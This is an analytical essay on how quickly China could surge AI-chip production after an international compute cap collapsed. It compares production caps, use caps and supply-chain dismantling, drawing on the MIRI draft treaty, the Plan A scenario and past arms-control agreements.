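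Idle plants would lose more because engineers improve yields by running wafers. AI chips would suffer most because their dies are larger. If defects became 50% more common while a plant was idle, the usual yield formula implies that the yield of a 137-square-millimeter phone die would drop from 70% to 59%. A 400-square-millimeter Ascend 950 die would drop from 35% to 21%, so the plant would lose about 40% of its good AI dies. Some experienced engineers would probably leave too, and stored photoresist would go bad within about a year.

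The restart time is a guess. SMIC's 16 months for a new line should be close to the maximum, because an idle plant already has its machines and connections. The table assumes six months to restart and a year to climb from half of normal output to full output. A plant that kept a full staff and ran test wafers every week might restart in two months and reach full output in six. It would then make 1.04 million H100-equivalents in two years, not much less than a plant that had been making phone chips. An agreement that stopped production without limiting staff or test wafers might therefore gain only a few months.

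Dismantling a plant adds far more time. If China kept the machines in storage, it would have to install them, get them working together and then run a full cycle. If they had been destroyed, it would also have to buy or build replacements, which could take many years for lithography scanners. The 30 months in the table covers only building a plant and running the first wafers through it, and assumes the machines are available.

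*AI breakout time*, a September 2026 proposal on the forum LessWrong, argues for a breakout time of at least two to three years, so that even a badly wrong estimate would leave about a year to react. This target is only loosely comparable with the delays in chip supply, because it refers to dangerous AI capabilities, which depend on existing models and chips as well as new ones. In the table, idle plants would take more than two years to supply 1 million H100-equivalents at the lower surge output but 20 months at the higher one. Dismantled plants would take more than two years in both cases.

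The cap's duration also matters, because plants that are allowed to make AI chips keep adding to the stock. At 42,000 H100-equivalents a month, they would make about 1 million in two years of full compliance. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner if two countries pause AI development but the amount of compute keeps growing. In one of its examples, a follower starts six months behind. With as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

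### Packaging, data centers and power

Packaging would probably be the next limit after logic and memory. If China used all of its current capacity of 156,000 package starts a month for Ascend 950s, with an 80% yield, it would make 1.5 million chips a year, equivalent to about 750,000 H100s. The base case needs a third more packaging capacity than China has now. A surge to the equivalent of 3 million H100s a year needs four times the current capacity, because its 25,000 logic wafers a month would supply dies for 625,000 packages.

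China is better placed to expand packaging than most other parts of chipmaking. Companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, as Epoch AI points out, and US controls don't explicitly cover much of the equipment for cutting, thinning and bonding dies. Chinese companies are already buying more of this equipment. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of die-bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Those machines particularly suit Huawei's plans for stacked chips, so only some of them would help with ordinary Ascend packages. The 950PR should also be easier to package than a chip with HBM, if its memory does sit apart from the logic dies.

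China could expand its packaging capacity during the eight months before the first new dies arrived. If capacity doubled by then, it would support 1.5 million H100-equivalents a year, and China would have about 2 million more H100-equivalents two years after the collapse. Over the same period, 25,000 logic wafers a month could supply dies for 4 million. Packaging all of those dies would require a fourfold expansion in eight months, which seems unlikely unless the government had prepared for it. The higher surge outputs are therefore more realistic for the second year of a breakout than for the first.

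Packaged chips also need networking chips and server processors, which Huawei has apparently been getting from TSMC. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei is stockpiling the networking equipment. If TSMC stopped supplying these parts when the cap collapsed, Huawei would have to use its existing stock or ask SMIC to make replacements, which would leave fewer wafers for Ascends.

Data centers take about as long to build as chips take to make. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), citing Epoch AI, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned construction of one using about a gigawatt would take 12 months. A government that started building when it started its new wafers could therefore have smaller sites ready before the chips arrived. It could also take over existing data centers from commercial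 customers.

Finke uses the four-month figure to recommend four months' notice before a party may withdraw from an agreement. The figure comes from a scenario in which a state outside the agreement already has the chips and only has to house them. If a state made its own chips, the notice would usually expire before wafers started on the day of notice were finished. But with an eight-month production cycle, a government could start wafers four months before giving notice and have its first new chips when the notice expired. If it started them eight months before giving notice, it would have those chips when it gave notice.

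The power needed depends on the chip. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which contains 384 Ascend 910Cs, performs about 300 quadrillion operations per second and draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system. At its rated speed, it is equivalent to about 300 H100s. If the Nvidia system draws 140 kilowatts, a reasonable round figure, Huawei's draws about 550, or 1.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The Ascend 950 may be more efficient, so a range of 1 to 1.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent seems fair, excluding cooling.

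| Surge output per year | New data center power needed each month | Gigawatt-scale sites under construction at once, at 12 months each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million H100-equivalents | 80–150 MW | 1–2 |
| 3 million H100-equivalents | 250–450 MW | 3–5 |

Total electricity would not be a serious obstacle. Even 4 million H100-equivalents, the two-year total at the higher rate, would draw at most about 7 gigawatts. Running nonstop, they would use around 63 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 0.6% of the roughly 10 trillion that China consumes. Delivering hundreds of megawatts to particular sites would be harder, because it takes substations, transformers and cooling equipment. If those were delayed, China would have the chips well before it could use them all.

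## Whether the extra compute would be enough to matter

A breakout reserve threatens an agreement only if four things are true:

1. China can make AI chips without foreign inputs.
2. It can make them before other countries respond.
3. The chips are enough for a training run that matters.
4. The other side cannot offset them with chips of its own.

The size of the threat is hard to judge because it can be measured in relative or absolute terms. Huawei's production is tiny compared with American output, but a year of it could in principle provide enough computing power for a larger training run than any developer has disclosed.

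### Whether China could make chips alone, and in time

China cannot make AI chips alone, because its plants still depend on foreign scanners, photoresist and some foreign memory. Chan (2026), a China researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that export controls can slow China's AI progress in the near term but are unlikely to halt it in the long run. A breakout, however, does not require lasting self-sufficiency. A cutoff would probably take months to reduce output much, so a more defensible claim is that China could make chips for about a year without new foreign supplies, possibly at a falling rate.

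Imported chips may matter more than domestic ones. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire calculated that if Nvidia sold China three million of its H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 is similar to the H100 but has faster memory, so three million would be more than three times Huawei's 2026 output in computing power. However, imports would probably stop if a cap collapsed, while Chinese plants would keep producing. Inspectors could also count the imported chips beforehand from Nvidia's sales records.

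Timing is a better reason for doubt. New wafers take five to eight months to become chips, and the training run then takes weeks or months. If other governments notice the breakout on the first day, they have most of a year to respond with sanctions, threats or a buildup of their own. If they notice after six months, the first new chips may already be arriving. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that the US may learn of major Chinese advances one to two years late, and suggests that China could hide computing clusters at aluminum smelters or near large dams. That is speculation about Chinese strategy, but the claim depends on when other governments find out as well as on how fast the chip plants work.

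### From chips to training runs

The time a training run takes depends on its size, the number of chips and their utilization, which is the share of their rated speed they achieve in practice:

days = FLOP in the run ÷ (H100-equivalents × 989 trillion × utilization × 86,400)

The last number is the number of seconds in a day. The table assumes 40% utilization, which is reasonable for a well-run Nvidia cluster. It compares a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents with Huawei's entire 2026 output, which Epoch AI estimates at 880,000.

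| Size of run (FLOP) | What it compares with | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 880,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Leading models since GPT-4 in 2023 have exceeded this | 3 days | 8 hours |
| 10^26 | Some models had passed this by 2025 | 29 days | 3 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4, the largest known run | 146 days | 17 days |
| 10^27 | Above any disclosed run | about 290 days | 33 days |
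| 5 × 10^27 | The trend in the largest runs, extended to late 2026 | 4 years | 166 days |

The comparisons come mostly from Epoch AI, which lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. Epoch estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs kept to that trend, they would reach about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026.

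Outsiders can't check whether the extra compute would be enough to matter, because the leading companies often keep their training compute secret. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters whether anyone will train a model with 10^27 FLOP before June 2027, so a run of that size still seemed uncertain in September 2025.

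By this conversion, one year of Huawei's output could repeat the largest known run in less than three weeks. But this assumes that all the chips work together as one cluster, which would be difficult. The 2026 output consists of 1.5 million chips of several types, many of them already with customers. Huawei's largest system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links 8,192 chips, so the whole output would fill about 180 such systems. Epoch AI points out that even within one system, the network can't carry full-speed traffic between all the chips at once. Data traveling between distant chips also passes through shared links that may be congested.

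Huawei is deploying a cluster of 256,000 Ascend 950s, which is a more realistic size for a single run. It would equal about 128,000 H100s and would take 23 days to perform 10^26 FLOP or 229 days to perform 10^27.

A run that long would be hard to justify commercially, because better chips and algorithms would appear before it finished. Still, Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. A government in a breakout could also add new chips to the cluster as they arrived.

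### What developers have trained on Chinese chips

The conversion is useful only if Ascend chips can complete a large training run. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge amount of text to teach it general patterns, then post-train it to adjust its behavior. Pre-training usually takes most of the computing power, so a chip's success at post-training is weak evidence that it can handle pre-training.

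The best-known evidence against Huawei's Ascend chips is DeepSeek's failed attempt to train its R2 model on them, which became public in August 2025. The evidence from DeepSeek's later models is mixed. Huawei said its chips did part of the training for V4-Flash, a version of DeepSeek's V4, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. A team led by Huawei also post-trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro on Ascend 910Cs, adjusting every weight, but Tom's Hardware notes that this does not show the chips can pre-train a frontier model from scratch. As of June 17, 2026, none of China's top models were known to have used domestic chips for pre-training, according to *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026).

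That changed two weeks later, when the Chinese delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0. The accompanying document, *LongCat-2.0*, describes training the model from start to finish on "AI ASIC superpods", using more than 35 trillion tokens of text, without needing to return to an earlier saved version. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses about 48 billion for each token. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports a cluster of more than 50,000 Chinese chips.

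Meituan has not named the chip it used to train LongCat-2.0. 数智前线's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026) reports from its own sources that it was Huawei's Ascend. xyzlabs's *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* cautions that outsiders inferred the specific model, the 910C, from technical clues such as the memory per die. If the chips were 910Cs, they may contain TSMC dies and foreign memory. LongCat-2.0 would then show that Huawei's designs and software can support a large training run, but not that Chinese plants can supply the chips for one.

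China Telecom provided a second case in November. It trained Xing4.1-Preview, a model with 285 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). China Telecom's engineers designed the model around the chip, which multiplies matrices quickly but has limited memory bandwidth. They used 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrow ones, which raised training speed by about 10%. They gained a further 16% by dropping a method in which groups of chips wait for each other to finish successive layers.

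China Telecom is now training a trillion-parameter model, and the team described problems that had not appeared at the smaller size. At one point the larger model had a lower training error than the smaller one but did worse on tests. The engineers traced this to small numerical differences between the software used for training and for running the model. A government attempting a run a hundred times larger than LongCat-2.0 would probably meet more such problems.

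These projects took years of preparation. Meituan began working with Chinese chips in 2023 and had to write many basic software components that Nvidia's customers get ready-made. The Chinese company iFlytek began training on Ascend the same year, and at the peak more than a thousand engineers were working on the problem at its headquarters. Baidu has also trained models on its own Kunlun chips, so the necessary experience is not limited to Huawei's customers.

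A more demanding test may come soon, as DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). For now, the 2025 failure seems to reflect immature software more than a basic hardware limit.

### How efficiently Ascend chips train

LongCat-2.0's training run also provides a check on the assumed 40% utilization. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. With 48 billion active parameters and 35 trillion tokens, the run used about 10^25 FLOP, or one fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

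*训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) reports that the cluster processed more than a trillion tokens a day once training was running steadily. That is about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP a day. If the cluster had 50,000 Ascend 910Cs, equivalent to 40,000 H100s, it could in theory perform 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day, and utilization was only about 8%. If the reports counted each die as a separate card, the cluster was half as large and utilization was about 17%.

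Both figures are probably a little low, because the six-operation rule leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to each other in long texts. LongCat-2.0 is also hard to train efficiently. It uses just 3% of its parameters for each token, so the chips spend a lot of time moving data. Even with these caveats, the gap from 40% is large enough to matter.

Other evidence is more favorable to the 910C. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it performs 60% as well as an H100. The 910C has about 80% of an H100's rated computing power, so if an H100 achieves 40% utilization, the 910C achieves 30%. China Telecom's team said that its 910Cs initially trained at 60% of the efficiency of Nvidia chips with the same rated computing power, and that tuning raised this to 93%. On the same assumption, that would be about 37% utilization, but the team was describing its own work in a promotional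 livestream, and its cluster was one sixth the size of Meituan's.

| Basis | Utilization | 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10^27 FLOP on 880,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard assumption | 40% | 29 days | 33 days |
| China Telecom's claim | 37% | 32 days | 36 days |
| DeepSeek's comparison | 30% | 39 days | 44 days |
| LongCat-2.0, one die per card | 17% | 69 days | 78 days |
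| LongCat-2.0, two dies per card | 8% | 146 days | 166 days |

A range of 10% to 30% seems reasonable for a very large Ascend run today. At 10%, training takes four times as long as it would under the standard assumption.

The delay matters less when new chips keep arriving, because total computation grows with the square of time. In one scenario, a surge delivers 83,000 H100-equivalents a month, starting eight months after a cap collapses, and every chip is added to the run as soon as it arrives. The run would reach 10^27 FLOP in month 13 after the collapse at 40% utilization, or in month 19 at 8%. It would reach 5 × 10^27 FLOP in month 19 at 40% utilization, or in month 32 at 8%.

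It is fairly safe to conclude that the chips would be enough for a training run that matters, up to 10^26 FLOP, which is only ten times larger than a run a Chinese company has already completed on domestic hardware. A 10^27 FLOP run is plausible but would need a much larger cluster of Ascend chips than anyone has shown to work. Matching the likely frontier of late 2026 would probably take more than a year and a half.

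### How Huawei compares with Nvidia

Even a successful Chinese run might not matter if the US could easily do more. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s and Huawei the equivalent of 880,000, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The figure is about 6% at the end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range most favorable to Huawei. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, the figure could stay near 1% through 2028.

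McGuire reached a similar conclusion by multiplying production estimates by the chip specifications in Huawei's and Nvidia's roadmaps. In the more aggressive of two scenarios, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Their total computing power still falls from 5% of Nvidia's to 4% and then 2%, because Nvidia's chips improve faster and Nvidia also makes more of them. In the less aggressive scenario, the figure falls from just under 3% to 1% by 2027. The two analyses use some of the same public information, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than if they were independent. But the gap is so wide that even a large error would not change the conclusion.

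The reasons for the gap will change. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and that its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, which makes a total gap of almost 200 times. By 2028, Nvidia's advantage in memory supply falls to 11 times, but its advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte rises to 9 times, for a total of about 100. More memory alone would not let Huawei catch up. In Epoch AI's extreme case, Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers provide in 2028, and its output still reaches only 11% of Nvidia's.

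At its average 2026 rate, Nvidia makes as much computing power in two weeks as Huawei does in a year. This comparison leaves out other large US sources, such as Google's chips.

Existing stocks are less lopsided. CSIS projected that the US would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, although the American chips were more powerful on average. More than half of China's chips were weaker Nvidia models made for the Chinese market. CSIS argues that national totals are not decisive, because China needs only enough chips in one place for one developer to match the leading American developers.

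Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If one American developer received the same share of Nvidia's 2026 output, it would get between 2.3 million and 3.5 million H100-equivalents. A Chinese developer with all of Huawei's output would have roughly 25% to 38% as much, even though Huawei's output is only about 4% of Nvidia's.

Giving everything to one developer would hurt other Chinese companies, which are already short of computing power. Chi and Xu (2026), in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, reported that in December the founder of the AI company MiniMax gave its new model 50 points out of 100 and blamed limited compute. A government could still order it, but the US government could do the same with far more chips. The five best-equipped American developers together probably used less than half of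 the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

The US could therefore offset a Chinese breakout, except if the cap had also stopped production for Nvidia. In that case, Nvidia's suppliers would have to restart, and TSMC takes four or five months to make a chip. Until new chips arrived, the US would have to rely on its existing stock, which would still be much larger than China's unless the agreement had required both sides to reduce their stocks to similar levels.

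### When share matters and when the absolute amount does

Share of compute is the right measure if the cap's collapse starts a race and the danger to each side is falling behind. China could add a million H100-equivalents and still lose ground if the US added ten million. An American government that cared only about staying ahead would have little reason to worry about China's reserve, while China would have good reason to fear a collapse.

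The absolute amount of compute is the right measure if the purpose of the cap was to keep everyone below a dangerous level of AI. Suppose training runs become dangerous at 10^27 FLOP. A Chinese run that reached that amount would be just as dangerous whether American companies had one million chips or a hundred million. The US could not offset the run by training a bigger model, because that would create a second dangerous system. Only stopping the run or making its results safer would help.

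The argument about the reserve therefore fails in a race, because the US can offset the extra chips. When the aim is to keep AI training below a dangerous level of compute, the argument depends on where that level is. The reserve is clearly large enough to break a limit as low as the 10^24 FLOP in some treaty proposals, since training LongCat-2.0 alone took ten times that much. If AI becomes dangerous only well above today's frontier, say at 10^29 FLOP, the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would have to run for nine years to reach that level, even at 40% utilization.

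China might also choose not to use its chips this way. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers are less interested in human-level AI than in using AI throughout the economy, from factories to health care. That makes a secret rush to train one very large model less likely while relations are calm. It is weaker evidence against a breakout, because the government might change its priorities after an agreement collapsed, and companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba already talk about building human-level AI.

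A fixed amount of compute also becomes more useful over time. LongCat-2.0 used about as much training compute as the leading models of 2023, yet Meituan reports that it scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, against 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some of that progress came from better algorithms. Chinese developers have also trained models on the output of stronger American ones, a technique called distillation, which Chan considers helpful but limited. A cap that held back every frontier model would leave them less to copy, but it would not stop algorithms from improving. If the cap lasted for several years, the same rate of chip production could therefore pose a greater threat at the end than at the beginning.

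## Capping chip production or capping training

A use cap that lasted for years would also give China time to accumulate chips. Its plants could legally run at full speed throughout, and the government could use the whole stock for training on the day it withdrew. A production cap would keep the stock smaller, but both countries would lose useful chips and would have to let inspectors into their plants.

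A use cap lets both the stock of chips and the rate of production grow. A production cap limits the stock, but it limits how fast plants could make chips only if it also covers their capacity. For example, a plant permitted to make 30,000 chips a month might have the machines to make 100,000.

### Five years under each cap

Suppose China has 2 million H100-equivalents when a cap begins and retires a fifth of its stock each year. Both numbers are guesses, because the CSIS count of Chinese chips mixes strong and weak models and Scher and colleagues say only that AI chips typically last a few years. The stock then follows a simple rule:

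next year's stock = 80% of this year's stock + the year's output

A cap at replacement level would allow 400,000 H100-equivalents a year, less than half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The table compares this with a complete ban and with three versions of a use cap, all of which start at 1 million a year. The last column shows how long a training run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the projected size of the largest runs in late 2026 if the trend continues, would take on the whole stock at 20% utilization.

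| Rule | Output in year 5 | Stock after 5 years | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on production | 0 | 0.7 million | 15 months |
| Cap at replacement level | 0.4 million | 2 million | 5 months |
| Use cap, output stays flat | 1 million | 4 million | 10 weeks |
| Use cap, output grows 50% a year | 5 million | 11 million | 4 weeks |
| Use cap, output doubles every year | 16 million | 27 million | 11 days |

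No state could put every chip it owns into one run, so the times are more useful for comparing the rows than for forecasting. The bottom row is an extreme case. Its 16 million is within Epoch AI's range for Huawei's output in 2030, but that range depends on generous assumptions about memory.

The value of a production cap depends mostly on how fast China's output would otherwise grow. If output stayed flat, a use cap would leave only twice as many chips as a replacement cap, which might not justify the trouble of capping production. If output doubled every year, the use cap would leave more than 13 times as many. The plants would also be making 1.3 million H100-equivalents a month when the cap collapsed, enough to match the stock under the replacement cap in about six weeks.

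Even a replacement cap would leave far more than the roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents that could break a 10^24 FLOP limit within days, so preventing such a rapid breach would require removing existing chips.

Better algorithms would also reduce the benefit of a production cap. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, 13 times as many chips are equivalent to a little over two years of algorithmic progress, and twice as many to about eight months. A production cap without limits on research would therefore lose much of its effect within a few years, which is one reason their draft agreement restricts both production and research.

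Retired chips are another weak point. Owners often retire chips because newer ones are cheaper to run, so someone could switch the old ones back on. A replacement cap would work only if owners had to prove they had destroyed an old chip for each new one. The draft already counts retired chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction.

### What the MIRI draft would limit

MIRI's November 2025 draft mainly caps how chips are used and makes a cap on production optional. Article IV prohibits anyone from training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or from using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. New runs above 10^22 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Article VII provides for continuous on-site checks of how chips are used in every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Operators must switch off any chips whose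 use inspectors can't verify.

Article VI covers production. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the fabrication of its logic dies and memory to its installation in a declared data center. Any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Paragraph 7 allows the agreement's governing council to limit total yearly output to stop parties from building enough capacity for a rapid breakout. The limit is meant to let states replace aging chips and expand modestly for approved uses.

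The council doesn't have to set such a limit, however, and Article III requires consensus for any new decision. The United States and China would be its first members, so either could block a limit. The head of the agreement's technical body can tighten the training thresholds for 30 days in an emergency, but the draft doesn't extend that power to chip output. Until the council agreed on a limit, monitored plants could produce any number of chips. Negotiators could reverse this default by writing a limit into the treaty and requiring consensus to raise it.

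The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Sales of AI chips within or between member states have a presumption of approval, while sales of equipment for making AI chips need the council's consensus. The council must consider the risk that the buyer's country will withdraw. Scher and colleagues reason that a chip is useful for only a few years, but a plant can keep making chips for much longer.

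This may be the hardest rule for China to accept. Because it covers sales within a country, the US could stop a Chinese toolmaker such as SiCarrier from selling SMIC a machine for its AI chip lines. The rule also seems to have a large gap, because Article VI lets members sell each other equipment for advanced chips other than AI chips. SMIC could buy machines to make phone processors and later use the same line for AI dies. The draft leaves the full list of AI chipmaking equipment to an annex, which would have to specify how to treat machines that can make both kinds of chip.

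Some of the controls on use could slow a breakout too. The draft suggests connecting chips with slow network links, which would let them run existing models but not train new ones. Replacing the links would probably take weeks, while making new chips would take months. The draft also suggests switches that would let the council disable chips remotely. Scher and colleagues think truly secure hardware controls are probably two to five years away. A state that designs its own chips would be in the best position to get around the switches.

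### Dismantling the supply chain instead

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving AI chips in existence might make breakout time too short. They estimate that if the world decommissioned the chips and their supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They decided against proposing this because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI and thought a more permissive agreement would be politically easier. They are also optimistic that strong verification would be enough if governments were willing to enforce the rules.

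China would plausibly need a decade to resume chip production only if the agreement destroyed its lithography scanners. If the scanners were kept in storage, China could produce its first new chips in about two years, based on the surge estimates above. If it had to develop its own scanners, the wait could be close to a decade, since Low and colleagues forecast large-scale domestic use at 7nm around 2035.

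A less drastic option is to stop making new AI chips but leave existing ones alone. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) call this a chip production moratorium in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They argue that it avoids many of the problems of checking how chips are used, because rivals need to confirm only that no new advanced chips are being made. They think it could delay dangerous AI by decades if it began early enough. It becomes less effective with each year of waiting, because more advanced chips will already exist.

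Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to verifying that a plant has shut down, but think the technology for inspecting running plants, for example to enforce a maximum number of chips, needs significant further work. A cap at replacement level would therefore be harder to verify than a ban, though easier for governments to accept. Their claim that rivals could easily verify a ban may be too optimistic for China, which could hide a small production line inside an existing factory.

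### Plan A and a growing stock of chips

The best-known plan that lets the stock of chips keep growing is *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by a team of forecasters at the AI Futures Project. They present it as a recommendation and call it Plan A. In it, the US and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, describes an agreement under which the two governments would allow chip plants, including SMIC's, to send AI chips only to licensed customers. Auditors from both countries would check the plants. It estimates that the governments could also locate 98.5% of existing chips. All of these chips would go to data centers that both sides could inspect. After a pause, developers would resume training under a limit on AI capabilities that the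 two countries would raise together.

Plan A lets chip production exceed replacement level. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates from the plan's growth rates that the world's AI compute would increase about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The argument for this growth is that progress through more compute is probably safer than progress through new algorithms. For example, developers could run large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning nobody can follow. Algorithms are also more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects.

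The authors expect any deal to end eventually, so they want to use the time it buys to make progress on safety. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades, but the Iran deal lasted barely two years.

Plan A relies on Mutually Assured Compute Destruction to prevent either side from using its larger stock after a collapse. *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest, quotes the original text: "China's new datacenters will be in Canada, and America's in Mongolia". If the deal failed, the US and Canada would try to seize the Chinese data centers, and China would destroy them first. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. Forethought adds that each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running.

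A country that lost its data centers but kept its chip plants could rebuild them, so Forethought argues that the plan works only if each side can destroy the other's plants as well. Plan A would put the plants in special economic zones for that purpose. China would have to accept that the United States could attack the plants China built to escape American pressure.

Forethought also doubts that either government would carry out the threat. A nuclear threat deters an attack because the victim would retaliate, but here a government that destroyed its rival's data centers to enforce the deal would lose its own data centers in return. The stakes would also rise with the amount of compute. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. By that estimate, if the deal collapsed in 2033,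 the explosion would be about 25 times faster than without the extra compute.

According to *Executive summary*, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, thinks building more data centers is a good idea only if rapid scaling has large benefits and both verification and compute destruction are reliable. If Chinese chip plants survived the deal's collapse, the deal would not meet the condition of reliable compute destruction, even if every Chinese data center in Canada were destroyed.

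Forethought leans toward at least starting with the opposite approach. Governments would ban new compute and new chip plants and let AI advance slowly through software. If that proved unsafe, they could still allow more chips later. Reversing Plan A would mean destroying valuable data centers and plants, which people would be very reluctant to do. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer overall.

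In a discussion of Plan A, the AI Futures Project said that the stricter Plan S, a complete pause, "might even be better than Plan A". Another contributor to the project favored heavily restricting the supply of compute while algorithms continued to improve, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

A harsher proposal is to destroy many existing chips along with the plants and their most advanced machines. Checking that no supply chain exists would be easier than checking that no forbidden research is happening, and hidden chips would eventually wear out. Until then, they would matter more because everyone else would have fewer chips. In the five-year example, 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents would equal 0.4% of the largest stock, 5% of the stock under a replacement cap and 15% of what remained after a production ban. If the hidden chips wore out at the same rate as the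 rest, only a third would be left after five years. A hidden plant could keep replacing them, so domestic chipmaking would make China harder to constrain than a country that could only hoard imports.

### What the Iran deal and the naval treaty limited

The 2015 Iran deal limited both production capacity and stored material. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100 for ten years and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium for 15 years. With only one of these limits, Iran would have kept either a large stock of partly enriched uranium or enough centrifuges to quickly produce more. Together, the two limits lengthened the estimated breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

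A cap on installed chipmaking machines or on wafer capacity would correspond to the centrifuge limit, and would be stronger than a cap on the number of chips made. A cap on finished chips, spare dies and memory stacks would correspond to the uranium limit. Iran put its surplus centrifuges into monitored storage and could use them only to replace broken ones. A replacement cap would treat chipmaking machines similarly.

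Iran, however, needed little enriched uranium for civilian purposes and could send its surplus to Russia, whereas Chinese companies already want more AI chips than they can buy. The nuclear limits also applied only to Iran, which got relief from sanctions in return, while a compute cap would require both the United States and China to give up something valuable.

The way the Iran deal ended would also worry China. The US withdrew in May 2018, just over two years after the limits took effect, while Iran was still complying. Iran exceeded the uranium limit in July 2019. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that a country might give up capacity, keep its promises and still lose the benefits.

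The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was closer to a production cap between rivals. It limited the total tonnage of battleships and other capital ships, and allowed the US and Britain five tons each for every three of Japan's. The parties agreed to build no new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and after that to replace a ship only once it was 20 years old. Scher and colleagues note that they also had to scrap dozens of capital ships and tell one another when they replaced one.

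The treaty also shows how production can shift to whatever a cap leaves out. It set no limit on the number of smaller cruisers, and the major navies soon competed to build them. A cap on AI chips could similarly lead plants to make phone processors, or chips that fall just short of the legal definition of an AI chip. Under Plan A, governments might need tradable production permits for consumer chips if output seemed likely to reach about twice current levels, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

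The comparison is weakest on timing. Japan announced its withdrawal in December 1934, and the treaty expired two years later. Japan began building its first new battleship, *Yamato*, in November 1937 and commissioned it in December 1941, so its rivals had seven years' notice. New AI chips would take less than a year. Rivals could also see a battleship under construction and knew roughly how powerful it would be, while better algorithms can make existing chips more useful without any visible change.

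### What each side would gain or lose

Both governments would have to decide whether a production cap was better for them than years of unrestricted output. Suppose the US has about 20 million H100-equivalents and adds about 20 million a year, while China starts with 2 million, as before.

| Rule and growth over five years | US stock | Chinese stock | US advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both capped at replacement level | 20 million | 2 million | 10 to 1 |
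| Use cap, output flat in both countries | 74 million | 4 million | 18 to 1 |
| Use cap, only Chinese output doubles every year | 74 million | 27 million | Less than 3 to 1 |

A production cap would keep China from falling further behind if it expected its plants to grow slowly, but would stop it from catching up if it expected them to grow quickly. The United States would have the opposite incentives. Each government would therefore find the cap most attractive when it was pessimistic about its own industry, and both are unlikely to be pessimistic at once. Both could still favor a cap if they came to fear the technology more than each other.

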